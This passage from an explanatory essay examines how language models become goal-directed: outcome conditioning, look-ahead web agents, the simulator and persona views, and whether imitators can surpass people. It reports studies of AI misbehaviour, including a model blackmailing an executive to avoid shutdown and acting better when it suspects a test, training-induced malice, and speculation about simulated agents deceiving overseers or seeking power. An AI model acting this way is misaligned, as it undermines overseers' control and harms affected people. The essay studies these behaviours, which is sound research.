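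where Q is the success rate of an action drawn at random from the original policy. In the example with actions A and B, the gain is 60%. But if two equally popular actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, conditioning raises the overall rate from 50% to only 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible improvement. Always taking the better action would give 50.5%.

The guarantee fails in the gambling game because aiming for a return of exactly 1 is different from aiming for a high average return. Russo gives another example with 100 options, where 99 have erratic returns averaging 0.5 and one reliably returns about 0.9. Counting only fairly high returns as successes picks out the reliable option. If the threshold is too high, the successes come mostly from erratic options that happened to do well, and the resulting policy is worse than choosing at random. Asking a model for a very high return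 can therefore produce a risky action.

### Expecting a worse player to finish the game

Outcome conditioning can also fail when the user has chosen the right target. Douglas and colleagues demonstrate this with a game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Choosing three diamonds always scores 1. Choosing a heart first scores 1 half the time, whatever the player chooses next. Any other sequence scores 0. The best strategy is therefore to choose a diamond every time.

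Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. On average, four of every eight games begin with a diamond, and one of those continues with two more diamonds and wins. The other four begin with a heart, and two of those win. So 1/3 of winning games begin with a diamond, and a model conditioned on winning chooses a diamond first only 1/3 of the time.

The model is right about the random players. But if it begins with a diamond, it will choose diamonds for the other two cards as well, because every winning game that began with a diamond continued that way. It would always win from that opening, yet it opens with a diamond less often than the random players did, because they usually lost from there. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence, meaning that the model chooses its first card as if a less capable player would choose the rest. Russo's guarantee still holds,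 because the model wins 2/3 of its games, compared with 3/8 for the random players.

Retraining the model on its own games corrects the mistake. In these games, a first diamond always wins and a first heart wins half the time, so each round of retraining and conditioning on winning doubles the odds of a first diamond. Its probability goes from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, 4/5, 8/9 and so on towards 1.

Douglas and colleagues proved that this process converges on an optimal policy under the following assumptions:

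- The game has a fixed starting situation, a fixed length, and a finite number of situations and actions.
- What happens next depends only on the current situation and action.
- The reward is all or nothing, comes at the end, and depends only on the final situation and action.
- The original policy gives every action some probability in every situation.
- Each round conditions exactly on success, as if the model had unlimited data and learned from it perfectly.

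For a single choice, the proof is short. Each round multiplies an action's probability by its success rate and rescales, so after k rounds

Pₖ(a) ∝ P₀(a) P(R | a)ᵏ.

The probabilities of less successful actions shrink towards zero relative to the probability of the best action. In the example with A and B, the probability of B rises from 10% to 33%, then 69%, then 91%. In longer games, the same argument applies first to the last move and then to each earlier move in turn, because the value of an early move settles once the later moves have settled.

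Actual training doesn't satisfy the last assumption. Russo notes that the method doesn't force a model to explore, so progress could stall if it settles on a poor policy too early. Chance also makes convergence harder for methods that train one policy to meet many different targets. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) cites counterexamples in which such training never converges in random environments. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates how the results depend on the environment's randomness, and finds stable behaviour when there is very little of it.

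Douglas and colleagues used tic-tac-toe to test retraining. They trained a small network on all 255,168 possible games, conditioned it on winning, and had it play an opponent who moved at random. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 1/2. When it moved first, the network averaged 0.57 without conditioning and 0.71 with it. One round of retraining on 10,000 of its own games raised the conditioned score to 0.82, and a second round raised it to 0.83. Its score when moving second also rose, from 0.62 to 0.68, although it had moved first in all the games used for retraining.

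The experiment is better evidence that retraining helps than that it helps by reducing incoherence. The researchers measured incoherence as the divergence between the network's predictions with and without conditioning on a win, which should approach zero as the policy approaches the optimum. When the network moved first, the divergence fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a fall only in the limit, but two rounds were too few to confirm the explanation.

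Repeated retraining is also very close to reinforcement learning. Russo considers a developer who collects new runs after each small update towards imitating the successful ones. Each update then points in the same direction as one made by REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. The distinction between outcome conditioning and reinforcement learning, which Christiano lists separately, largely disappears once a model trains on its own successes. Developers commonly train models this way in post-training, when they sample many answers, keep the good ones and train the model to produce more like them.

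### Comparing the predicted results

An outer loop uses P(R | s, a) directly. The program collects some possible actions, has the model predict the result of each, scores each prediction, and takes the action with the highest score. With the same two actions as before, it compares 0.2 with 0.9 and picks B every time, regardless of how often people choose B, as long as B is on the list.

But the list usually comes from a language model too. If the program samples three proposals independently from a model that imitates people, they will include B only 27% of the time, since 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. The loop then succeeds 39% of the time, slightly less often than outcome conditioning. The program would need to sample 22 proposals to have a 90% chance of including B. Asking the model for three different actions would solve the problem in this example, but not when the best action is one of thousands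 that people rarely think of.

An outer loop can also have predictor-policy incoherence. Suppose it uses the model of random card players to predict how often a player wins after each first card. The model correctly predicts 1/4 for a diamond and 1/2 for a heart, so the loop always plays a heart and wins half its games, while the conditioned model wins two thirds. The loop would play perfectly if it compared whole sequences of three cards, because the model correctly predicts that three diamonds always win. The loop therefore needs forecasts that account for what it will do next. The forecasts must also describe what happens when the program takes an action, rather than when an informed expert does, or the loop will have the same auto-suggestive delusion as the share-trading model.

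Picking the action with the highest score is also risky, because that score may be the biggest overestimate. Underestimates can also persist. A commenter on the essay *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* describes an agent that can take a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note. If its model wrongly predicts that taking the ten will leave it with nothing, the agent takes the five and never discovers the error. The usual remedy is to have the agent take some random actions while the model is learning. This is safe with banknotes but dangerous when a wrong action can delete someone's files.

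Outcome conditioning is less likely than an outer loop to select unusual actions. Since P(R | s, a) can't exceed 1, conditioning can't raise an action's probability above P(a | s) / P(R | s). Suppose half of all travellers reach Oxford on time, and one in 10,000 does so by cancelling a stranger's reservation to free a seat, which always works. A model conditioned on arriving on time would choose to cancel the reservation twice in 10,000 attempts, on average. An outer loop with that option on its list would choose it every time, provided the option had the best forecast and the score ignored the stranger.

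This protection depends on the requested outcome being fairly common. Suppose the target is a seat on a sold-out train, which only one traveller in 5,000 gets. If one traveller in 10,000 gets a seat by cancelling a reservation, then half of the successes involve cancelling one, and so do half of the conditioned model's choices. Repeated retraining also weakens the protection, since each round can multiply the probability of such actions again. One commenter in the forum thread gave about a 45% chance that Decision Transformers are a much safer form of trial and error than reinforcement learning, because they learn to imitate poor results as well as good ones and aim for good results only when asked. That hope is reasonable for modest targets and a single round of training.

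### Do simulated outcomes help real agents?

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built WebDreamer, an outer loop for agents that use websites. At each step, the language model GPT-4o proposes several actions and discards irrelevant ones. It then describes in words how the page would change after each remaining action, and rates the imagined result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The program averages several ratings for each action, carries out the action with the highest average, and repeats the process on the real page that results. In one example, it chooses the "Electronics" link over "Office Products" and over typing "Disk" into a search box.

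On three tests, WebDreamer completed more tasks than an agent that acted without looking ahead. Its success rate was 23.6% instead of 17.6% on VisualWebArena, 37% instead of 26% on Online-Mind2Web, and 25% instead of 20.2% on Mind2Web-Live. The last two tests used only 100 and 104 tasks, so the gain on Mind2Web-Live was five tasks. The gains depended on the quality of the forecasts. When the much smaller model Qwen2-VL-7B made them, WebDreamer did slightly worse than the agent without look-ahead on two of the three tests. Training that model on 3.1 million examples of actions and their effects on web pages recovered most of the gain.

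An agent can also look ahead by trying actions for real and then going back. This kind of search scored 26.2% on VisualWebArena, slightly higher than WebDreamer, but took four to five times as long. It also requires a website that the researchers can reset. On a real shopping site, an agent can't count on being able to undo an order, so Gu and colleagues argue for simulating actions first.

WebDreamer worked best when it forecast only one step ahead. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), shallow look-ahead takes little computation but can miss later consequences, while the computation needed for deep search grows exponentially. With three options at every step, looking three steps ahead means considering 27 sequences of actions.

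Later systems apply the idea to other tasks. In *MCP-Cosmos* (2026), an agent simulates a series of calls to software tools and revises its plan based on the simulated replies before carrying it out. In *MLE-World* (2026), a language model predicts the output of a machine learning program, including any error, before anyone runs it. The training data includes failed runs because a model trained only on successful ones is least accurate on faulty programs, where its predictions would be most useful.

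The most careful test so far found much less benefit from forecasts. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, gave agents a tutorial for each of 360 everyday computer tasks. One copy of a model proposed three actions and another, the judge, picked one. The judge was also given written predictions of the results in some runs, and real screenshots of the results in others. The researchers obtained the screenshots by saving the state of a virtual computer, trying each action and resetting, so no world model could make more accurate forecasts. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed within 50 steps. Any forecasts the agents had were for one step ahead.

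| What the agent had | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no tutorial | 34.5 | 44.9 | 65.7 |
| One proposal, tutorial | 45.6 | 51.7 | 68.2 |
| Three proposals and a judge, tutorial | 46.8 | 57.4 | 71.0 |
| The same, plus predicted results in words | 40.2 | 54.0 | 71.7 |
| The same, plus real screenshots of the results | 43.1 | 57.5 | 70.7 |

When the agents had a tutorial and a judge, even perfect forecasts barely improved their results. Looking two or three steps ahead made little difference either. Forecasts did help agents without tutorials, which fits the WebDreamer results. A tutorial already explains what many of the actions will do, so agents that have one gain less from forecasts.

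Nguyen and colleagues examined the failures and found that the judge often couldn't determine whether a task was finished or making progress, even when shown a picture of the real outcome. For these agents, the weak step was scoring the results rather than predicting them. Scoring is harder here than in chess, where a program can recognise checkmate with certainty, because the judge has to work out whether, for example, a spreadsheet meets a request written in ordinary language.

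Agents that can choose when to look ahead don't use the option well. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that many agents seldom consulted a world model, even when it would have improved their foresight, and that more capable models consulted it less. When agents did consult it, they often simulated only one future or followed their own reasoning instead of the simulation. So far, these systems look ahead most reliably when a programmer has written code that makes them compare predicted outcomes before acting.

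### An oracle or an actor?

The person who asked *how would a language model become goal directed* on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that outcome conditioning yields an oracle for some actor to consult, not an actor. In the same reply, they granted that an oracle would still be dangerous, though less so than a system that takes actions.

The difference between an oracle, which only gives answers, and a system that acts can be a single line of code. The published code for the Decision Transformer passes each predicted action to the game, and WebDreamer's loop executes the action with the best score. If a programmer changed that line in either system to display the action instead, the system would become an oracle. The model would make the same predictions in either case, so it is the complete loop that acts, not the model alone.

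Because the loop carries out its own choices, it can respond to what happens. If the fast train is cancelled, the next round of forecasts starts with the traveller still on the platform, and the program looks for another way to Oxford without anyone repeating the goal. A person who had consulted an oracle earlier would have to notice the cancellation and ask again. This feedback also limits the harm from poor forecasts, because each one only needs to be good enough for the next step.

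However, mistakes in the scoring become more serious. WebDreamer's three ratings measure only progress on the task, so an action that helps the user but harms somebody else can still get the highest score. A person who reads "cancel the reservation in seat 14" before it happens may object for reasons that nobody wrote into the score. The person may also see that a task is finished when the judge rates it as unfinished.

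These advantages depend on the person sometimes rejecting a recommendation. If they carry out every one, the oracle has the same effects as the automatic loop, only more slowly, and the combined behaviour would score just as high on MacDermott and Fox's measure of goal-directedness. Checking every recommendation is also tedious. On VisualWebArena's classified-ads site, WebDreamer took about 45 seconds per action, so a supervisor would have had to make a decision that often throughout the task. Faster agents would leave less time for each decision.

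The supervisor also relies on the system for information. The loop has already discarded most of the options, and the same model that chose the action may have written the forecast supporting it. This matters little for a train booking, which a person can check independently. But if no person understands the plan, approving it may mean little more than trusting the forecast.

The case for letting a person decide is therefore strongest when an action is hard to undo and the person can judge it. Gu and colleagues say that actions such as submitting an order, creating an account and changing privacy settings make the web difficult to search by trial and error. Meta's Muse already asks for permission before it buys something or sends an email. A fixed list of actions that need permission works well when an agent is limited to a few known buttons. An agent that can run any command needs a way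 to recognise irreversible ones. If it relies on the model's forecasts for this, a bad forecast can also stop it from asking the person.

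## When a model plays a goal-seeking character, whose goals are they?

A model can write a quarrel between a landlord who wants a tenant to leave and a tenant who wants to stay. Each character pursues a goal, but it would be odd to attribute either goal to the model. On one influential view, an AI assistant or an agent that books trains is also a character that a model writes. If so, developers who dislike an agent's goals need to change the character. If the model also has goals of its own, changing the character may not be enough.

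### A simulator and its characters

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a chatbot as playing a role. A prompt that users don't see introduces a character, usually a helpful assistant, and the model continues the dialogue as someone who fits the description would. Following the online writer janus, they call the combination of the model and its token-sampling procedure a "simulator", and the characters it produces "simulacra".

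A model settles on a character gradually, whereas an actor usually studies one part in advance. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, without having chosen an object. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. The model likewise keeps a range of possible characters open, as a predictor of chess games keeps several levels of skill open. A hidden note naming the object would fix the choice, and a written goal in an agent's prompt does something similar for the character.

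According to Shanahan and colleagues, the simulator itself has no beliefs, preferences or goals. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. On their account, the model was continuing the conversation as a character who wants to live might, and the remark did not reveal a hidden self with plans. The training text is full of such characters, including fictional AIs that turn on people.

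A simulator gains nothing when one of its characters succeeds, and would write the character's defeat just as readily if the story led there. This is somewhat reassuring, but Shanahan and colleagues warn against taking too much comfort from it. If the character can send email or use a bank account, it can swindle a user out of real money even though it is only a role.

The same disagreement came up in the Effective Altruism Forum thread. The commenter who hoped that Decision Transformers would be safer than reinforcement learning reasoned that the model would only simulate an agent, not become one. Another commenter replied that the same problem would arise with the simulated agent. If it were capable, it could treat both the model and the outside world as its environment, and might deceive people so that the model keeps simulating it, or seek power in the outside world. The second commenter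 expected the boundary between the character and the model to be much simpler than the one between the model and the world, so the simulation would add little protection.

The reply is right that a character in an agent loop has nothing to escape from, because the wrapper already runs its words as commands. The reply is less convincing about a character that outwits the model, because the character has no computing power beyond what the model uses to write it. The model would have to work out the scheme itself and predict it as the character's most likely next action. Such a scheme is improbable for a travel agent, but much less improbable for the villain of a story about a rogue AI.

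Shanahan and colleagues limit their account to base models and say that reinforcement learning may start to erode the distinction between simulator and character. An Astral Codex Ten essay on janus's idea argues that ChatGPT still only simulates. On this view, training that punishes bad characters leads it to simulate good ones, and it now always plays the same helpful assistant.

### How training selects a character

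Marks, Lindsey and Olah, three researchers at Anthropic, developed this idea into a theory of AI assistants in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They claim that during pre-training, a model learns to simulate many personas, based on real people, fictional characters and AI systems. They also claim that post-training refines one of these personas, which they call the Assistant, and that its traits largely determine how the finished product behaves. They think it makes sense to attribute goals to the Assistant, as readers do to characters in a novel, even if it is a mistake to attribute them to the network.

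The theory predicts that each training example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that request. This would explain a surprising finding by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to insert security flaws into code and found that it also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most people to be malicious. When the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code, writing it shows only obedience, and the training no longer makes the model broadly malicious. In another experiment, training a model to use outdated names for birds led it to say that the United States has 38 states, as a person in the nineteenth century might.

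One commenter objected that the theory could also have explained the opposite result. Most insecure code comes from well-meaning amateurs, so the theory would have seemed confirmed even if the model had stayed friendly. Marks replied that the examples looked egregious or malicious, rather than like ordinary mistakes. The result with bird names is harder to dismiss, as the commenter conceded, because few people today use those names. The objection is still a good reason to prefer predictions made before an experiment.

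Marks and colleagues also point to behaviour that post-training does not obviously explain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained sugar cravings by referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver in person, wearing a blazer and tie. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model completed them with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Training a model to be a helpful assistant is unlikely to create that goal, so it probably came from those stories.

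Further evidence comes from inside the networks. Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active after training made the model broadly malicious. It was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The bad behaviour increased when they strengthened the feature and decreased when they weakened it. Lu and colleagues found a direction in several models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction already existed in the base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. Post-training therefore appears to reuse representations of people, although Marks and colleagues warn that reused representations may be easier for researchers to find than new ones.

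Some of a model's behaviour does not fit any plausible character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 first answered no and then yes. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray the Assistant but did it badly, as an author who believes that water boils at 50°C might have a scientist say so. This explanation fits arithmetic errors, but if researchers applied it to every strange action, no behaviour could count as evidence against the theory that the model is playing a character.

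### Aims outside the character

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only source of goals in the system. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and might one day stop. People often draw the second possibility as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask.

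Between these extremes, a simple mechanism might choose which character to play. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. Developers then train it to say it doesn't know what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone asks about those Olympics. In the second case neither character lies, but the system as a whole conceals information it has. A developer who examined only the characters' motives would miss this concealment. A similar mechanism could keep users talking by switching to whichever character holds their attention, even if no character had that goal.

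A goal could also come from the plot. A model might write the Assistant into a story in which a decent character slowly becomes corrupt. The Assistant would not be planning its own corruption, so asking about its current intentions wouldn't reveal the danger.

Marks and colleagues describe several tests that provide evidence about these possibilities but don't settle them. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 receives a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting and continues with computer code, apparently because it treats the request as part of a file. We might expect an alien agent with a strong goal to pursue that goal even without the chat formatting, so this is mild evidence against the shoggoth view.

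Another test gives some evidence that preferences also affect what the model writes outside the Assistant's lines. In one example, a user says the model must calculate a probability with dice if a coin lands heads, or work out how to poison a city's water most effectively if it lands tails. The model has to continue the user's message by writing how the coin landed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. It also favoured the side that led to the preferred task across 50 versions that varied the tasks and which side went with each. Its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

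Post-training had therefore changed more than the Assistant's dialogue. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, or it may have learned to predict stories that go as the Assistant would like. Post-training may also have given other characters some of the Assistant's traits. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but under any of them, the network is no longer purely a predictor of the original text.

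Marks and colleagues give a reason to expect most goal pursuit to come from personas. A base model can already simulate agents with many different aims, so adapting one is a simpler change than building a new agent. They add that much more post-training could weaken this argument.

A rival account holds that the Assistant is a model of the system itself, whereas in a pure simulator it would be just another character, like an imitation of John F. Kennedy. A model playing Kennedy can't telephone his wife or sign his cheques, and it knows Python, which Kennedy didn't. A model playing an AI assistant does interact with users, files and a Python interpreter, as the role implies. Training in which the model acts and receives real results should therefore favour a fairly accurate self-description, although developers could still choose many details, such as its sense of humour.

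If this is right, developers can't assign any character they like and expect it to last. They could test this directly by using reinforcement learning to train a model that plays Kennedy on many programming tasks. The rival account predicts that the model would stop describing itself as a president in the 1960s. The Claude model that claimed to own a blazer shows that such corrections can be incomplete, but one error doesn't refute the account.

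### Do characters pass on their aims?

If an assistant is only one of many characters, stories about other characters might leave it unchanged. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested this by training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people. In most, one person gave another good advice, but in 100, the adviser was insulted partway through and then gave subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The researchers then tested the model in ordinary conversations about subjects the stories had not covered.

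After an insult, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations, but it never did so when the user stayed polite. The rate after an insult was 0.3% for the original model and 0.9% for a model trained only on harmless stories. The training had therefore passed on a conditional habit from human characters to an AI assistant, although fewer than 2% of the stories contained it.

Another experiment came closer to passing on a preference. In these stories, the helper always gave good advice. The helper's body language suggested a like or dislike of spreadsheet work, but no one mentioned this in the dialogue. The researchers then asked the model, Kimi-K2.6, to choose between a spreadsheet task and giving emotional support. The table shows how often it chose the spreadsheet task. It also shows how often the model chose logic puzzles over requests for comforting books and films, a choice that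 never came up in the stories.

| Training | Spreadsheet task chosen | Logic task chosen |
|---|---|---|
| No stories | 36% | 38% |
| Stories with neutral body language | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

Training on any stories can shift a model's choices, so the stories with neutral body language are the important control. Compared with that control, the liking for spreadsheets carried over strongly to logic puzzles, but the dislike barely did.

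Characters influenced the Assistant more when they resembled it. The researchers trained models on stories in which helpful people began talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive people began talking about crows. They also trained models on versions with the bees and crows swapped. The Assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When a prompt told the model to be dismissive, the pattern reversed, so the model had learned both habits and linked each to a type of character.

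*Story Imprinting* notes that these results complicate the persona selection model. A story about two colleagues gives no direct evidence about what the Assistant is like, and it seems unlikely that pre-training had already supplied a persona who talks about bees when given an instruction. The researchers suggest instead that the model applies patterns from the stories wherever its internal state is similar enough. In preliminary tests, stories about AIs did not have a significantly greater effect than stories about people, so whether a character acts like the Assistant may matter more than whether it is an AI.

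These were small, artificial sets of stories. The effect was much weaker when the researchers trained a base model on a mixture of the bees-and-crows stories and text resembling ordinary pre-training data. The experiments show that a character's traits can transfer to a model, but they don't measure how often ordinary novels have this effect.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, introduced a character from the start of training. They wrote a list of values, called a constitution, and had a language model insert short first-person comments based on it into about 10% of the training documents. They then trained three models, each with 3 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. The first model's data included the comments throughout pre-training, the second's only in the final stage, and the third's not at all. The first two were scored on exactly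 the same tokens, so comparing them isolates the effect of timing fairly well. All three then had the same post-training.

The researchers tested the models on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can still get the drug. The model that had seen the comments throughout chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the model that saw them late, and about 18 points less often than the one that never saw them. In smaller models trained on less text, the differences were only about 4 and 2 points.

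This benefit appeared only when the sample conversations in post-training expressed the same character. Minder and colleagues call the connection "persona binding". To check that some of what the assistant had learned came from pre-training, they removed every post-training example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model trained with comments from the start cited those articles at 21% of its usual rate, while the model that had never seen the comments never cited those articles.

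Minder and colleagues go further than their results support when they conclude that post-training can't install values a model didn't learn in pre-training, since *Story Imprinting* changed an assistant's preferences after its post-training was complete. The values of Minder and colleagues' models also appeared in the probabilities the models gave to written options. Like other stated values, these probabilities are weak evidence of what the models would do with tools.

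People who write training text rarely state all their aims. An employee who emails a colleague doesn't usually add that she wants to keep her job and stay alive, but both wishes affect what she writes. A model that imitates her well may reproduce the effects of those wishes even if no one asked for them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, warn that even ordinary human self-preservation and moral flaws could be seriously dangerous in an agent with superhuman abilities. They propose training AI to explain human behaviour instead of imitating it, arguing that a system can model an agent without being one.

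Some evidence suggests that models pick up self-preservation from stories about people. Grosse and colleagues estimated which training documents had most influenced a model's statement that it did not want to be shut down. One of the most influential was about a person struggling to survive in a desert. The study covers only what a model says, so tests of what models do are more informative.

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers as email agents at fictional companies. In one test, the emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers varied whether the company's plans conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions and whether the model faced replacement. Either condition could be enough to produce harmful behaviour, but the models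 didn't misbehave in control runs with neither. The models were therefore responding to the goal conflict or the threat of replacement, rather than using any secret they found.

The tests don't show whether the goals were the model's own or those of a character it was playing. Affairs, deadlines and threats are common in thrillers, so the model may have blackmailed the executive because the plot seemed to require it. But in a version that prompted Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested, it blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and only 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. If the model had only been following a plot, recognising the situation as invented should not have made it behave so much better. The figures fit an assistant that behaves better when it suspects a test, but they also fit one that stops taking the threat seriously.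 All of these models had been through post-training, so the results can't be attributed to imitation alone.

### Does a simulated goal count as a goal?

The philosopher John Searle argued that a simulated mind need not be a mind, just as a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. A weather program contains only a description of water. But playing chess requires only suitable moves in reply to an opponent's moves, so a program that simulates a chess player does play chess, whatever it is made of.

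When a character books a train, the booking is real if the command reaches the booking system and the traveller gets a seat. If the model has no tools and its character commits a murder in a story, nobody dies. The longing or fear that a character expresses may not be real either, since an accurate description of fear need not involve any feeling. Shanahan and colleagues make a related distinction when they say that a chatbot acts but doesn't act for itself.

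A network can play chess without trying to win. Karvonen's network played worse after random opening moves, whereas a player trying to win would have played as well as possible from the bad position.

MacDermott and Fox calculate their measure of goal-directedness as follows. For a single decision with k options, let U(a) stand for how well option a serves a proposed goal. The measure compares two ways of predicting the choice. One gives every option the same probability, 1/k. The other assumes that the system leans towards options that serve the goal:

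p(a) ∝ exp(β U(a)),

where β is the strength of the leaning, chosen to fit the observed behaviour as well as possible. The score is the average of log₂ p(a) − log₂(1/k), or how many bits the goal adds to the prediction.

Suppose there are four trains and only one reaches Oxford by noon. A system that always takes that train scores 2 bits for the goal of reaching Oxford by noon. A system that takes it 70% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time, scores 0.64 bits. One that chooses at random scores zero.

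Suppose another of the four trains goes to Cambridge, and a model plays a traveller bound for Oxford in half of its conversations and one bound for Cambridge in the rest. Each character scores 2 bits for its own goal. Across all the conversations, the goal of reaching Oxford scores only 0.21 bits, but the goal of getting each traveller to their own destination scores 2 bits. By this measure, the Oxford-bound character wants to reach Oxford, while the model's goal is to do what its current character wants. Both descriptions are correct, because the first covers only that character's conversations and the second covers all of them.

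The calculation can tell goals apart only in situations where they would lead to different choices. Shanahan and colleagues describe a test of this kind for a deceptive character. A dishonest car dealer talks to two buyers, one who knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another who knows its age but not its mileage. To overcharge them both, the dealer must lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. An investigator who plays both buyers can detect this pattern. The goal of overcharging explains which lie each buyer hears, while a general tendency to make things up does not.

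A pseudoconsequentialist such as natural selection can also score well on this measure. Marks and colleagues use a stricter working definition of agency. Like Yudkowsky's definition of a consequentialist, it requires reasoning about consequences, so it would exclude pseudoconsequentialists.

A critic could accept all of these measurements and still deny that the model has goals, arguing that a real goal must be stable. A few sentences can turn a helpful character into a hostile one, but a person who wants to be in Oxford doesn't stop wanting it because a stranger starts a different story. This objection is strongest against base models. The coin-flip experiment suggests that post-training can give a model preferences that persist even when it is writing the user's words. Stability is also a matter of degree, which researchers can measure. Minder and colleagues found that their models' values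 weakened after further training on unrelated material, but that the model given its values from the start kept its advantage.

Another critic might require a goal to be self-generated. The traveller's goal came from a prompt, and the Assistant's came from its developers and the people who wrote its training text. But a goal's origin can't disqualify it on its own, because employees pursue goals their employers set, and people don't choose the upbringing that shaped their desires. The critic can reply that a person can examine an inherited goal and reject it, and has something to lose if the goal isn't met. A model can write a speech rejecting its goal, but that speech may just be more dialogue for the character. None of the experiments described here tests whether the model has anything to lose.

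That last question matters for deciding whether a model deserves moral consideration, but much less to a passenger whose seat an agent has cancelled. It is more useful for the passenger to know which goal best predicts the agent's choices and whether that goal will still predict them after the prompt changes.

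## Can an imitator become more capable than the people it imitates?

In the forum thread *how would a language model become goal directed*, one commenter replied to Christiano's list that imitating a person won't lead a model to take superhumanly clever actions, even if the person has bad aims. If so, imitation limits the danger, because a model could do nothing cleverer than the people it copies.

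This agrees with an older view of imitation learning, that a perfect copy does exactly as well as its source. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that people are often confused about how an imitator could match its expert, let alone do better. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) argues that systems that learn by imitation can exceed human performance.

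As the older view holds, an exact copy of one person, working at that person's pace, would be no more capable than that person. But a language model learns from millions of people, and a program can use its predictions to act in ways that none of them did.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting a text may take more intelligence than writing it. One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors.

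Suppose one line reads "249,349, 389, 641". The writer could have picked two three-digit primes and multiplied them, which takes a minute on paper. A model predicts text from left to right, so it has to predict 389 from 249,349. A model that has learned that the smaller factor comes first can use the size of the product to narrow that factor to the 42 primes between 251 and 499. Guessing evenly among them gives a log loss of 5.4 bits. A model that can factorise the product has almost no loss. If the writer had put the factors first, the model would only have needed to multiply.

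Training therefore favours an ability that the writer never used. Yudkowsky argues that a model's score keeps improving as its ability passes the writer's, though he doesn't expect GPT models to factorise the products of very large primes. Ordinary text can also take more ability to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, which the scientists may not have been able to predict. People also make mistakes without trying, but a model has to know a good deal about a person to predict which mistake they will make.

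Yudkowsky also argues that these models' task is different from being a human, and harder, so it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do.

A published reply accepts that the task has no ceiling but rejects this inference. It points out that human brains also predict their sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would be about as hard as predicting text perfectly. For example, the brain of a physicist who analyses particle collisions would have to predict what the detectors will show. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar comparison between language models and people.

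The reply also argues that the best possible score is a poor guide to what a system with limited resources will learn. Some people would love to predict lottery numbers, but we can infer almost nothing from that about how they think. A model with limited computing power may predict a systematic human error most efficiently by going through the process that produces it, which would make the model's thinking more human. Random errors may not be worth predicting.

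One commenter illustrated this with a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption. A model that wins a third of its games has learned nothing about encryption, no matter how hard perfect play is.

In the discussion under his essay, Yudkowsky said he was only answering people who think that imitating human text prevents a model from becoming smarter than the people who wrote it. He is right that imitation doesn't prevent this. The reply is also right that his argument doesn't show how capable any particular model will become, or what kind of thinking it will use.

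Another commenter asked whether a model reasons well in order to predict what people write, or by predicting what a person would write at each step. The answer can vary by task. A researcher could ask a model to forecast the outcome of a news story directly, then ask it to predict the words of a person thinking the forecast through. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. The commenter thought that predicting human reasoning step by step would remain the most useful way to apply models to most economically important work until they were far more capable. Such a model can still go beyond its sources by combining steps that no one person would have combined, but it depends on people having written those steps down.

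### Ability that doesn't show in the output

A writer called Eli makes a related argument about the Go master Shusaku in notes posted online. Building a program that imitates Shusaku's play well enough to fool a scholar is harder than building one that beats him, because there are many ways to play better than Shusaku but only one way to play exactly like him. A perfect imitation would still win no more games than he did.

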